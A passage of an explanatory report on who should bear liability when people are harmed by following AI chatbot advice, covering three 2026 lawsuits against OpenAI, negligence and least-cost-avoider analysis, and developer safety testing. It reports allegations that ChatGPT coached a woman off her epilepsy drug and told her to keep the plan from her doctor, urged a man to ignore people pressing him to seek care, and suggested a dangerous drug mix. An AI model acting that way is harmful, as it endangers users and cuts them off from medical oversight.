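# Who Is Best Placed to Prevent Harm from AI Advice: Developers, Users and the Division of Fault

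## How AI advice leads to harm, and the legal terms involved

People ask AI chatbots about symptoms, medicines, contracts, savings and marriages, and many of them act on the answers. Sometimes a person follows bad advice and someone is injured or dies. At least two parties, the company behind the chatbot and the person who took its advice, could usually have prevented the harm. Courts were dividing losses between careless parties long before computers, mostly in cases about traffic, machinery and ships. How they divide a loss can change how careful each party is the next time.

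The *developer* is the company that trains an AI model and decides how it behaves. The *deployer* is the company that offers the system to the public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is both. The *user* is the person who asks for advice and acts on it, and in the cases below the user is also the person who got hurt.

### Three lawsuits from 2026

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old in Seattle, had epilepsy and had taken an anti-seizure drug for years. Her family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in late October 2026. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026) reports that she had learned her job was being eliminated and feared that her trouble with memory and speech would make it hard to find another. She asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her dose. The family alleges that ChatGPT produced a schedule that took her off the drug in about 25 days, later sped it up,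 described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery, and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. The family also says in KIRO 7's *Seattle woman's family sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT coached her off medication* (2026) that no doctor had recommended the taper.

Wan raised concerns about the taper with ChatGPT at least 158 times, according to chat logs described by The New York Times. A minority of the replies included advice to talk to her doctors and trust them. She died on 12 February 2026, and a medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. People taking their medication can also die this way, so her family will have to prove that the taper contributed. No court had tested that claim when EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) appeared on 28 October.

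Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, survived a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had steered him away from treatment beforehand, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. He had spent months asking it about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. By his account in Quartz, ChatGPT's advice was to stay at home, rest in a recliner, and consider the problem serious enough for a professional only after another eight to ten episodes. He went into hospital in July 2025.

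In *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing him, Winters says he had symptoms of the embolism for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else. On this account, bad advice delayed the treatment of a clot. But according to FindLaw, one of his doctors allegedly blamed the embolism itself on the weeks of immobility, which would mean the advice helped cause the clot. A court may have to decide how much of each happened before it can determine what harm better advice would have prevented. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*, replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care.

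The earliest of the three suits concerns Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California who died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents filed *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI Foundation* in San Francisco on 12 May 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT at first refused his questions about drugs, that an updated model began coaching him in 2024, and that on the day he died it recommended a dangerous combination. According to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, they also allege that ChatGPT made this suggestion unprompted and did not say that the mixture would probably kill him. They seek damages and a court order making OpenAI pause its health products. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that the conversations took place on a version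 of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It had retired the model, GPT-4o, in February 2026.

As of early December 2026, these allegations are all unproven. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes how families in related suits over deaths are still arguing in San Francisco about whether the developer can be held legally responsible.

### From question to injury

All three cases follow the same sequence, and each step gave somebody a chance to stop the harm. The user tells the system something and asks a question. The system answers, with or without a warning. The user may check the answer against another source, and then acts.

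The information a user provides limits how good the answer can be. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, lawyers for Nelson's parents attribute his death to two drugs combined with alcohol, and the alleged advice covered the two drugs. The answer was much worse if he had mentioned his drinking than if he hadn't. Users can volunteer such facts, and developers can train models to ask for them before answering, as a pharmacist would. Missing information seems to have mattered less in Wan's case, because her family says she kept reporting her symptoms.

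The developer mostly controls the answer itself. A model can decline to write a tapering schedule, or give correct information about why stopping a drug suddenly is dangerous. The Nelson case is unusual because his parents say an earlier version of ChatGPT did refuse. If they are right, OpenAI can hardly argue that refusal was technically infeasible in 2025, though it can still argue that blanket refusals would have deprived other users of useful information. The parents also allege that the advice conflicted with the safety measures OpenAI used to assess its own models.

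ChatGPT gave some warning in all three cases, which makes them harder to judge than cases with no warning. It sometimes told Wan to see her doctors, and it had warned Nelson about a different mixture of drugs. *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* (Small, 2026) recounts that it recommended a doctor to Winters early on and then stopped. The value of a warning therefore depends a good deal on when it comes. A warning in the first week does little for someone whose symptoms get worse in the fifth, and a reader who has seen the same caution many times may skip it.

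OpenAI's defence is strongest on whether users could have checked the advice. Wan was on a prescription drug, so somebody was prescribing it. Nelson had confided in his mother and visited a clinic with her the day before he died, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. NeuronFeed reports that Winters told ChatGPT that people at his church thought he was crazy for not getting treatment. Each of them could have consulted a better source with a phone call or a visit.

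The plaintiffs answer that the product discouraged the check. The clearest example is the alleged advice to keep the plan from Wan's doctor. Winters also alleges that ChatGPT told him to disregard the friends and relatives who wanted him to seek care. Nelson did not check because he trusted the chatbot. When his mother asked whether it was always reliable, he told her that it had access to everything on the internet and so "had to be right", according to the complaint excerpted in Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026). A developer has some influence over that belief through the tone of the answers and its advertising, even though the user decides whether to check.

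Only the user can take the last step, but the sequence repeats. Wan's taper lasted weeks, and each time she wrote back with a worry, she could have stopped and the model could have answered differently. A long conversation differs from a single wrong answer because evidence that something is going wrong accumulates and is available to both parties.

This report covers only harm to users who act on a chatbot's advice. Chatbots can also hurt people who never asked them anything, for example by producing false accusations or by helping a criminal. Those victims had no advice to check or decline, so the question of dividing fault between developer and user hardly arises.

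### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed in this way and that the failure caused the harm. It is hard to say how much care is reasonable, because almost any accident looks preventable afterwards.

The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Write B for the burden of a precaution, P for the probability of the harm and L for the size of the loss. Care is due when

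B < P × L,

that is, when the precaution costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If a precaution only reduces the risk, P stands for the reduction. Conveniently for the present subject, Hand was judging a victim. A barge had broken loose and sunk through other people's carelessness, its owner wanted damages, and Hand asked whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He decided that it should have, and the owner had to bear part of the loss.

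Some invented figures show how the test applies to a developer. Suppose users have 20 million conversations a year with a chatbot about changing a medication, and one in a million leads to an injury valued at 100,000 dollars. The yearly harm is then 20 injuries, or 2 million dollars. Training the model to ask two follow-up questions costs 1 million dollars a year and prevents 15 of the injuries, worth 1.5 million, so a developer that skips it is negligent. A second layer of review would cost another 1 million dollars and prevent perhaps half of the remaining five injuries, worth 250,000, so the developer may reasonably leave it out. The injuries that still happen when everyone has taken due care are the *residual loss*, which the victims bear under a negligence rule.

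The same arithmetic applies to the user. Suppose calling a pharmacist takes 20 dollars' worth of time and would catch any error. If following the advice carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a 100,000-dollar injury, the expected loss is 100 dollars, and a reasonable person would call. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is ten cents, and skipping the call isn't careless. Reasonable care therefore requires much more checking from a user who stops an epilepsy drug than from one who treats a mosquito bite. Courts don't usually do this calculation with real numbers, because they rarely have them, but judges and juries weigh the same factors.

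### Strict liability

Under *strict liability* the defendant pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. In the example above, the developer would also pay for the five injuries that remain after it adds the follow-up questions.

American law applies a version of this to defective products, and plaintiffs often plead it alongside negligence, as the parents of Adam Raine did in the 2025 suit described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A plaintiff still has to prove that the product had a defect. When the alleged defect is in the design, many courts compare the design's risks with the cost of a safer alternative. This comparison is close to Hand's test, so in a lawsuit over how a model answers questions, the two theories may differ less than their names suggest.

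### Dividing a 100,000-dollar award

Suppose both sides were careless, and a jury puts the loss at $100,000 and assigns each side a percentage of the fault. How much the victim receives depends on which rule the court applies.

Under *contributory negligence*, the old rule that a few American states keep, a victim at fault to any degree recovers nothing. *Comparative negligence* reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault. In its *pure* form, this applies however large that share is, so a victim who is 90% at fault still recovers 10% of the damages. *Modified* comparative negligence reduces the award in the same way but bars recovery once the victim's share reaches a threshold, which is 50% in one version and 51% in another.

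| Rule | Victim 30% at fault | Victim 55% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence or strict liability, with no reduction for the victim's fault | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative negligence | $70,000 | $45,000 |
| Modified comparative negligence, 50% bar | $70,000 | $0 |
| Modified comparative negligence, 51% bar | $70,000 | $0 |

The two modified versions differ only when the victim is about 50% at fault. A victim exactly 50% at fault gets $50,000 under the 51% bar and nothing under the 50% bar. Close to either threshold, a difference of one percentage point in the jury's estimate can decide whether the victim gets about half the damages or nothing, and nobody can measure fault that precisely. California, where all three families filed, uses the pure rule.

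*Joint and several liability* lets an injured user collect the full amount owed by all the defendants from any one of them. In a case with 100,000 dollars in damages, the user might be 30% at fault, the developer 40%, and a small company that built a health app on the developer's model 30%. If liability is only several, the developer owes 40,000 dollars and the app company 30,000, and if the app company is bankrupt, the user goes without its share. If liability is joint and several, the user can collect the full 70,000 from the developer, which must then try to recover 30,000 from the bankrupt company. If the user is instead 55% at fault, the developer 25% and the app company 20%, the user can collect 45,000 dollars from either defendant under pure comparative negligence with joint and several liability.

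The rule matters most when one defendant is *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay what it owes. Small deployers may often be judgment-proof, so joint and several liability gives a large developer a reason to care who builds on its model.

### Prevention, care and activity

An award of damages moves a loss from one party to another without reducing it, and lawyers' fees add to the total. If the only aim were to get money to injured people, health and life insurance could do it faster, without anyone having to prove who was careless. In two of these three cases, the injured person is dead and cannot be compensated. Much of the reason for asking who was at fault is therefore to influence later behaviour. A developer that expects to pay 2 million dollars a year for preventable injuries has a reason to spend up to that amount preventing them. A user who expects to recover only part of a loss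 has some extra reason to check the advice, though a user who fears for their life already has a much stronger one.

Developers and users can each lower the risk in two ways. They can take more *precaution*, which means doing the same thing more carefully, as when the developer adds a follow-up question or the user rings the pharmacist. They can also reduce their *activity level*, which means doing less of it, as when the developer offers medical advice to fewer people or the user asks fewer medical questions. Nelson's parents seek more precaution through their failure-to-warn claim and less activity through their request that OpenAI pause its health products.

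Negligence law is much better at judging precautions than activity levels. A jury can decide whether an answer should have carried a warning, but it has no good way to decide whether OpenAI should have answered 10% fewer health questions last year, or whether Wan should have opened the app less often. Strict liability influences the developer's activity level without a court having to judge it, because each additional conversation adds to the damages the developer can expect to pay.

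The line between taking precautions and reducing activity is blurrier for AI advice than for driving. When a model declines a question about tapering a drug, this is a precaution with that user, but it also means the developer supplies a little less advice. The refusal protects a user who would have misused the answer, but it also denies help to one who wanted to understand a schedule their own doctor had written.

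## The least-cost avoider test applied to AI advice

A model that refuses to write a tapering schedule protects one user at another's expense. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that every dispute over harm is two-sided in this way. In one of his examples, a confectioner's noisy machinery disturbs a doctor at work. Restraining the confectioner, which is what most people would consider, also does harm, so Coase asked whether the extra doctoring is worth the lost sweets.

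Suppose the noise costs the doctor 100 dollars a week. He could move his consulting room for 40, or the confectioner could buy quieter machinery for 60. If the law makes the confectioner pay for the noise, he will offer the doctor between 40 and 60 dollars to move. If the law allows the noise, the doctor will move at his own expense. The room moves either way, and the law only settles who pays for it. Economists call the general claim the Coase theorem. *Juris Prudence* (Medema, 2014) gives a typical statement of it, that parties who have clear rights and can bargain for free will reach the same efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start.

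Chatbot users can't bargain like this. No single user can pay OpenAI to retrain a model, and if a million users tried to pool their money, each would prefer that the others paid. Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, saw the same obstacle in road accidents. According to Medema, he called Coase's idea ingenious but regretted that it seldom worked in practice. If people can't bargain their way out of a bad rule, the law's initial choice of who bears the loss matters a great deal.

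In 1965 Calabresi listed the questions that should decide which side bears the loss. He asked which side could better judge the risk, which could better judge how accident-prone the other was, which could build that knowledge into prices, and which could insure more cheaply. He also asked whether making one side liable was likely to end with neither bearing the loss. For AI advice, the answers conflict. A developer can count how often its model gives bad answers about epilepsy drugs, but the user knows she has epilepsy. Prices carry little information about risk when everyone pays the same subscription, or nothing. Calabresi was also considering whole classes of people, such as drivers and pedestrians, so on his approach the cost of one phone call from Bowen Wan to her doctor matters less than the total cost to users in her position of checking what a chatbot tells them.

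### From the cheapest avoider to the best judge

The idea gets its name from Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He took it as given that accident law exists mainly to minimise the combined cost of accidents, avoiding them and running the legal system. The law should therefore find the "cheapest cost avoider" and make that party responsible. In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), the judge Richard Posner thought this a useful way to start thinking about legal rules, but he complained that Calabresi had condemned the negligence system as absurd without looking into how it worked in practice. The same complaint applies to AI, where it is easy to claim, without investigating, that one side could have prevented a harm more cheaply.

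*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) proposed changing what a court has to decide. It began with a defect in the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing. Suppose an accident would cost 100 dollars, and the injurer could prevent it for 5 dollars and the victim for 50. The injurer can leave the precaution to the victim, who would recover nothing if they failed to take it. The victim then spends 50 dollars to prevent the accident, 45 more than the injurer would have spent.

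Calabresi and Hirschoff would have the court leave Hand's calculation to the parties and decide only which of them was better placed to make it and act on the result. That party bears the loss, whether or not it was careless, and can decide for itself which precautions are worth taking. Sometimes that party is the victim. For example, a baseball fan who picks a seat with no protective screen can weigh the view against the risk of a stray ball better than the club can.

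Their treatment of warnings bears directly on chatbots. They imagined a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning is of little use to a buyer who can't tell whether he is the one in a million, and the manufacturer, which can look for a safer design, remains the better judge. If the manufacturer also sells a test that identifies the people at risk, and there are plenty of substitutes for the product, the buyer may become the better judge. If the product is the only drug that will save the buyer's life, he can't act on the warning, however clear it is.

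A standing notice that a chatbot makes mistakes is like a warning that a product will harm one person in a million. It doesn't tell the user whether a particular answer is wrong. A model that asks which other medicines the user takes, and explains why it matters, is more like a test that shows who is at risk. The user also needs an alternative to the chatbot's advice, and someone who can call a doctor has a better one than someone who has no doctor.

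A manufacturer also cannot escape liability by prohibiting a use that it knows will happen anyway. Calabresi and Hirschoff thought that the maker of a lawnmower need not protect someone who takes it out on the road, but that a label against mowing near rocks should not excuse the maker when a rock hits somebody. OpenAI's reply to Scott Winters, that ChatGPT "is not a doctor", looks more like the label about rocks, because the company knows that people ask chatbots about their symptoms all the time.

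In a footnote, the two authors concede that the best judge of a risk isn't always the party best able to act on it, and that a court must then weigh one advantage against the other. Segal (2026) argues in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* that AI has made this mismatch normal. The physician, driver or loan officer at the scene looks like the cheapest avoider but has no real control over the system, so he would put liability on whoever can best observe and govern the risk at scale. That is usually the developer, which can see millions of conversations while the user sees one. But a chatbot user has more freedom than a loan officer whose bank has installed a scoring system, because she can close the app and ring somebody.

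### A worked example

To apply the test to a chatbot, a court or legislature would list the precautions each side could take, such as the developer training the model to ask follow-up questions or the user phoning a pharmacist. It would estimate the burden of each precaution, including the loss of useful answers that a more cautious model would withhold, and how much harm the precautions would prevent, alone and in combination. Then it would consider who has the information to make this comparison without a court's help, and who would behave differently if they had to bear the loss.

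The figures below are invented. They are in dollars per question, for some kind of medical question on which bad advice is dangerous.

| Who takes care | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Developer only | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| User only | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Both | 2 | 7 | 9 |

The total is lowest when both take care. If the law could make only one of them take care, it should choose the developer, because the total would then be 11 dollars, compared with 14 for the user alone. The name "least-cost avoider" is a little misleading, because the party with the cheaper precaution isn't always the right choice. If checking cost the user 2 dollars, less than the developer's 3, the total with user care alone would still be 12 dollars, because the user's check prevents less harm than the developer's precaution. The user becomes the better single choice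 only if checking costs less than 1 dollar.

If checking instead costs the user 9 dollars, the total is 19 dollars with user care alone, 14 with care by both, and still 11 with developer care alone, which is now the cheapest option. Developer care alone becomes cheapest once a check costs more than 6 dollars, because after the developer has taken care, a check reduces the expected harm only from 8 dollars to 2. If the developer has done nothing, the same check reduces the harm from 20 dollars to 10 and is worth up to 10. Users therefore have less reason to check a safer model, and a user who skips a 9-dollar check on a well-trained one acts sensibly.

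The 4-dollar user might be a nurse who knows which reference work to open, and the 9-dollar user might be someone who would have to take an afternoon off work to see a doctor. For an expert, the answer can be the opposite. Suppose a hospital pharmacist's check costs 1 dollar and leaves an expected harm of 2 dollars, or 1 dollar if the developer also takes care. The total is 3 dollars with the pharmacist's check alone and 5 dollars with the developer's precaution added. With numbers like these, a developer could reasonably sell hospitals a less guarded model than it offers the public.

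Scale also matters because users must repeat their checks, while much of the developer's cost is fixed. A contributor to *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues for designing against user error because a single central change spares every user from having to be constantly careful. If safety training costs $3 million, that is $3 a question over one million questions and 30 cents a question over ten million. Scale helps less when a precaution's drawbacks recur in every conversation, as when refusals deprive people of good answers.

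### Whom liability can deter

The last step in the test is to ask whether liability would change what a party does. If it wouldn't, there is no point in making that party liable, however cheaply they could prevent the harm. *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, by the law professor Kyle Logue (March 2026), makes this point central to its proposal that AI companies should pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of their systems, whether or not anyone was at fault.

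Logue sets three conditions for this kind of liability. First, the company must be the "cheapest deterrable cost avoider", meaning the one that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost among those whom liability would influence. Second, consumers must be people whom liability would not influence. Third, the remaining risk must consist of separate, insurable accidents, so that the company can reasonably include the cost of insurance in its price. He thinks physical injuries from AI meet all three. A federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation would pay fixed benefits without using juries, and would bar claims under state law for the injuries it covers.

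Logue argues that liability doesn't deter consumers because they misjudge risks and because their insurance hides the cost. A health insurer doesn't raise a customer's premium for taking medical advice from a chatbot, so the customer saves nothing by being careful or choosing a safer product. He calls this the first-party insurance externality (first-party insurance covers the buyer's own losses).

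In the worked example, the case for making the developer responsible is stronger if the user would never check the advice, whatever the law said. Making the user responsible would then leave the total cost at 20 dollars instead of reducing it to 14, while making the developer responsible would still reduce it to 11.

The insurance argument works better for minor injuries than for the lawsuits of 2026. Health cover pays for treatment but can't restore a life, so a person deciding whether to stop an epilepsy drug has good reason to be careful whatever the premium. For deadly risks, Logue has to rely on users misjudging the risk. Sam Nelson's alleged belief that ChatGPT "had to be right" would be an example, since a user who is certain of an answer sees no loss to avoid. But the developer could take the easy precaution of correcting that belief, and if that works, users can be deterred after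 all.

Under a no-fault scheme, an administrator could ignore whether OpenAI had been careless, but would still have to decide how much of the harm to Wan and Winters the advice had caused.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to the strict liability proposal on insurance grounds. Victims often already have health insurance, so a company's liability insurance would cover some of the same losses, and customers would pay for both. If strict liability prevented $1 of harm per question but added $2 to the price through insurance, users would be worse off. Geistfeld grants that strict liability might make AI safer where negligence is hard to prove. He and Logue disagree about whether the extra safety would be worth the premium, and nobody has the accident data to settle it yet.

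Logue reaches a different conclusion about financial and legal advice. The developer may well be the least-cost avoider of careless advice there, and he would hold AI advisers to a heightened duty of care and a duty of loyalty, with strict liability when they botch a transaction. But he would not make them pay for every loss. When the stock market falls, all the clients lose money at once, so no insurer can spread the loss. A tenant who loses a deposit because of a badly drafted clause, however, has suffered an isolated loss, much like the injuries that Logue considers insurable. The market-risk argument therefore doesn't by itself explain why legal advice should be treated like financial advice.

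The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used the same test in 2024 to reach the opposite result when it objected to the FAIRR Act, a US Senate bill. The bill would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. A brokerage with a compliance department is obviously better placed to prevent violations than the maker of a general-purpose model. Cato argued that even an individual who knows no securities law is probably the least-cost avoider, because that person needs legal advice about one known activity, whereas the provider would have to guard against every violation that anyone might commit.

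The provider's cost of preventing harm should be compared with the combined cost to all users, not the cost to one. Suppose a consultation with a lawyer costs 400 dollars, a compliance programme for the chatbot costs 10 million dollars a year, and both work equally well. Consulting lawyers is then cheaper only if fewer than 25,000 users a year need one, and a popular chatbot could easily exceed that number. Users must also know that they have a legal question. Someone who has heard a tip from a brother-in-law at the company may have no idea that trading on it could be a crime, and having the model mention that possibility costs far less than a programme against every conceivable violation.

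Cato's argument is stronger when the user means to break the law. As the LessWrong contributor points out, a user can refrain from deliberate misuse with almost no effort, while the designer has to outguess an intelligent opponent. But this reasoning has little bearing on someone who asks for advice in good faith and gets hurt by following it. Cato's other worry, that plaintiffs will sue the developer because it has the money, does apply to good-faith users, since a party's wealth doesn't show that it could have prevented the harm at the least cost.

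### The limits of choosing one avoider

The test suits accidents that either side can prevent alone. In the first version of the worked example, a court that correctly named the developer as the least-cost avoider and let the user off would produce a total cost of 11 dollars a question, when 9 was possible. Preventing harm from bad medical advice will often require care from both sides, because the developer doesn't know what the user has left out and the user doesn't know what the model has got wrong.

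A single rule for all users adds to the loss. Suppose checking costs half of them 4 dollars and the other half 9. The average cost per question is lowest, at 10 dollars, when the developer always takes care and only the 4-dollar users check. Requiring everyone to check raises the average to 11.50 dollars, and excusing everyone raises it to 11. A court could adjust the duty to the person, as negligence law already does to some extent for professionals, but it would need to know who could have checked easily. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) reject a single answer for AI as a whole. They would use negligence for some applications and types of harm, and products liability, strict liability or new legislation for others.

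Courts will also struggle to observe the costs. Only the developer knows what a safety measure costs in money and lost usefulness, and it has an interest in a high estimate. The user's burden includes embarrassment, travel and the fear of losing a job, none of which is documented. The developer also partly shapes the evidence of what happened in a conversation. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) analyses how developers of medical AI can design both the recommendations and the record on which a court will later judge them. A model that ends every answer with advice to see a doctor creates a record that makes the developer look careful, even if users have long since stopped reading that advice.

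A party that knows the test can also spend money to make the other side look like the cheapest avoider. Guttel (2007), in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*, warned that ordinary negligence analysis encourages this. In the worked example, suppose the developer spends 5 dollars a question on a verification tool that cuts the user's cost of checking from 4 dollars to 50 cents. The tool costs more than it saves, but it makes the user the cheaper single avoider, at 10.50 dollars against the developer's 11. If the court therefore leaves the loss with the user, the developer skips its own precaution and pays 5 dollars instead of 11, while the total cost rises to 15.50.

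Each side may also wait for the other to prevent the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, modelled an accident that either of two strangers could prevent. Each knows their own cost of care but not the other's, and each cost is equally likely to be anything from zero up to the full harm. If there is an accident, a court finds out both costs and holds the party with the lower cost liable. Anyone who takes care spares both parties from liability but bears the cost alone. They call this a "tragedy of common safety", and calculate that each party will take care only when it costs less than 38% of the harm, whereas the optimal threshold is 50%.

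The 38% figure results from a mistake. It comes from solving *x* = (1 − *x*)², where *x* is the cutoff as a share of the harm. The right-hand side multiplies the chance that the other party does nothing, 1 − *x*, by the chance that the other party's cost is higher, also 1 − *x*. But these chances aren't independent. If the other party did nothing, its cost must be above the cutoff, so a party exactly at the cutoff is certain to have the lower cost and to pay. The equation should be *x* = 1 − *x*, which gives 50%, and the shortfall disappears when two similar parties act at the same moment.

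The problem of one party relying on the other to take care returns when they act in turn, as developers and users do. Suppose the user can see that the developer has taken no care. Let *x* and *y* be the highest costs, as shares of the harm, at which the developer and the user will take care. The developer, moving first, pays only if the user also does nothing and turns out to have the higher cost, so *x* = 1 − *y*. The user infers that a developer who did nothing must have a cost above *x*, so *y* = (1 − *y*) / (1 − *x*). Solving the two equations gives cutoffs of 38% for the developer and 62% for the user. Ideally, the developer would take care up to a cutoff of 50%, and the user would always step in when it had not. Instead, they have an accident about 24% of the time, and for a harm of 100 dollars the average total cost is about 43 dollars rather than 37.50. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's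 own cutoffs for this version, 29% and 59%, are a little low, but they also show that the party that moves first relies on the one that moves second.

Putting the whole loss on the user, who has the last chance to prevent it, makes this worse. In the model, the user then always takes care and nobody gets hurt, but the developer never takes care, even when it could have prevented the harm for 1 dollar and the user has to spend 99. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer fines for skipping a precaution, whether or not an accident follows, because the developer then gains nothing by relying on the user to catch the error. A regulator setting such a fine needs to know the general range of costs on each side, but not what care would have cost in a particular case. They admit to assuming an ideal regulator. Their solution also requires insurance to take the accident loss off the victim, and no policy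 can do that when the victim dies.

They would leave most contracts out of the model, reasoning that the parties usually discover each other's costs. But when a user accepts a chatbot's terms of service, she doesn't learn OpenAI's costs, and OpenAI doesn't learn what it would cost her to see a doctor.

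## What developers can do to prevent harmful advice, and what it costs

Developers rarely publish what a safety measure costs them, but OpenAI publishes test results with each new model in documents called system cards. Most of these results count answers that break OpenAI's own rules, which is much easier than counting users who come to harm.

### Safety training

*Safety training* changes how a model answers risky requests. Experts write or grade answers to difficult questions, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the good ones. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update of 3 October 2025 that did this for conversations about mental distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts.

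OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates from live traffic that answers falling short of the company's rules became 65% rarer in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% rarer where users seemed too attached to ChatGPT. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared more than 1,800 answers to hard cases found a smaller gain, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than from GPT-4o, the older model in the Nelson case. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was acceptable, so training could not have satisfied them all.

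By 2026 OpenAI was also using a harder test, in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with ChatGPT and adapts to its replies. The table, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), shows the percentage of replies that stayed within the rules.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4 | 98.7 | 81.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6 | 96.5 | 83.9 |
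| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1 | 98.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1 | 98.9 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1 | 96.1 | 90.1 |

The June update cut failing replies on self-harm from 14.8% to 3.3%, but the rate rose to 9.9% with the model that replaced it in August. OpenAI still released the August model because trials with real users had shown no increase in bad answers, and said it would look into why the two kinds of test gave different results. Its next major model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three categories, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Developers evidently can't do safety training once and keep the gains, since a new model may lose some of what the old one had learned.

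Small failure rates add up over a long conversation. If every reply carried the same independent risk, a simulated user who got 20 replies would have about a 49% chance of getting at least one bad reply from the June model and about an 88% chance from the August model. Real users are much less hostile than the simulated ones, and failures probably cluster in a few conversations. But Bowen Wan raised concerns about her taper at least 158 times, and even a model that is nearly always right can give a bad reply in a conversation that long.

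Training also reduces factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer of them than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of questions that OpenAI had chosen to provoke such errors, including one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. But training can't supply a fact that the user leaves out.

### Asking for missing facts and admitting uncertainty

A model can ask for missing facts before it answers. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but not to AI. A second panel of physicians compared these with the models' answers in 3,500 reviews. The physicians who wrote answers failed to ask for needed context more often than GPT-5.5 Instant did, and they missed more warning signs. However, OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and the physicians were replying in writing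 to strangers, while most doctors work in a consulting room, where they would routinely ask questions and could examine the patient.

A follow-up question takes the user a few seconds and some patience to answer. It helps only if the model asks it and the user answers truthfully. A student who is embarrassed about his drinking may leave it out of both his first message and his answer.

People also play down their symptoms. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026. The researchers collected 960 recommendations about how urgently a patient needed care, and in 52% of the emergencies the system recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). It recognised strokes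 and severe allergic reactions but missed cases of diabetic ketoacidosis and of developing respiratory failure. When a description minimised the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were nearly 12 times higher. Patients who play down their symptoms would probably do the same if asked how bad they feel, so asking for a blood sugar reading might work better.

The study appeared in February, and OpenAI has replaced its default model several times since, so the 52% is probably out of date.

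Stating uncertainty is easier still, since it takes only a sentence. It works if the model has low confidence in the answers it gets wrong. The model won't add a caveat to a wrong answer it is confident in, and a caveat on every answer gives the user no more information than the standing notice that chatbots make mistakes. OpenAI lists clearer explanations of uncertainty among the improvements in GPT-5.5 Instant but gives no separate figure for their effect.

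### Checking an answer with a second model

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built the most thorough of these independent tests. They took 100 cases from real consultations in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions by how much each would help or harm the patient. They then scored 20 general models and four medical search tools, mostly in May and June 2026. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

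More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a test the patient needed. The true figure may be lower, because the automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. The questions also came from doctors, and the systems might do worse with patients, who would usually supply less information.

The medical search tools, which look up guidelines and articles before answering, had the lowest error rates. General models improved when a second model reviewed their answers, as long as the final reviewer was a strong model. Teams of models from different companies did better than teams from a single company, presumably because their models make different mistakes. The reviewer reads the same conversation, so it also lacks the information about the user's drinking, though it may detect that the first model didn't ask.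 Wu and colleagues regard this kind of review as a safety check that developers could automate, but each extra model adds computing and some delay to every answer.

### Detecting a crisis and calling in a person

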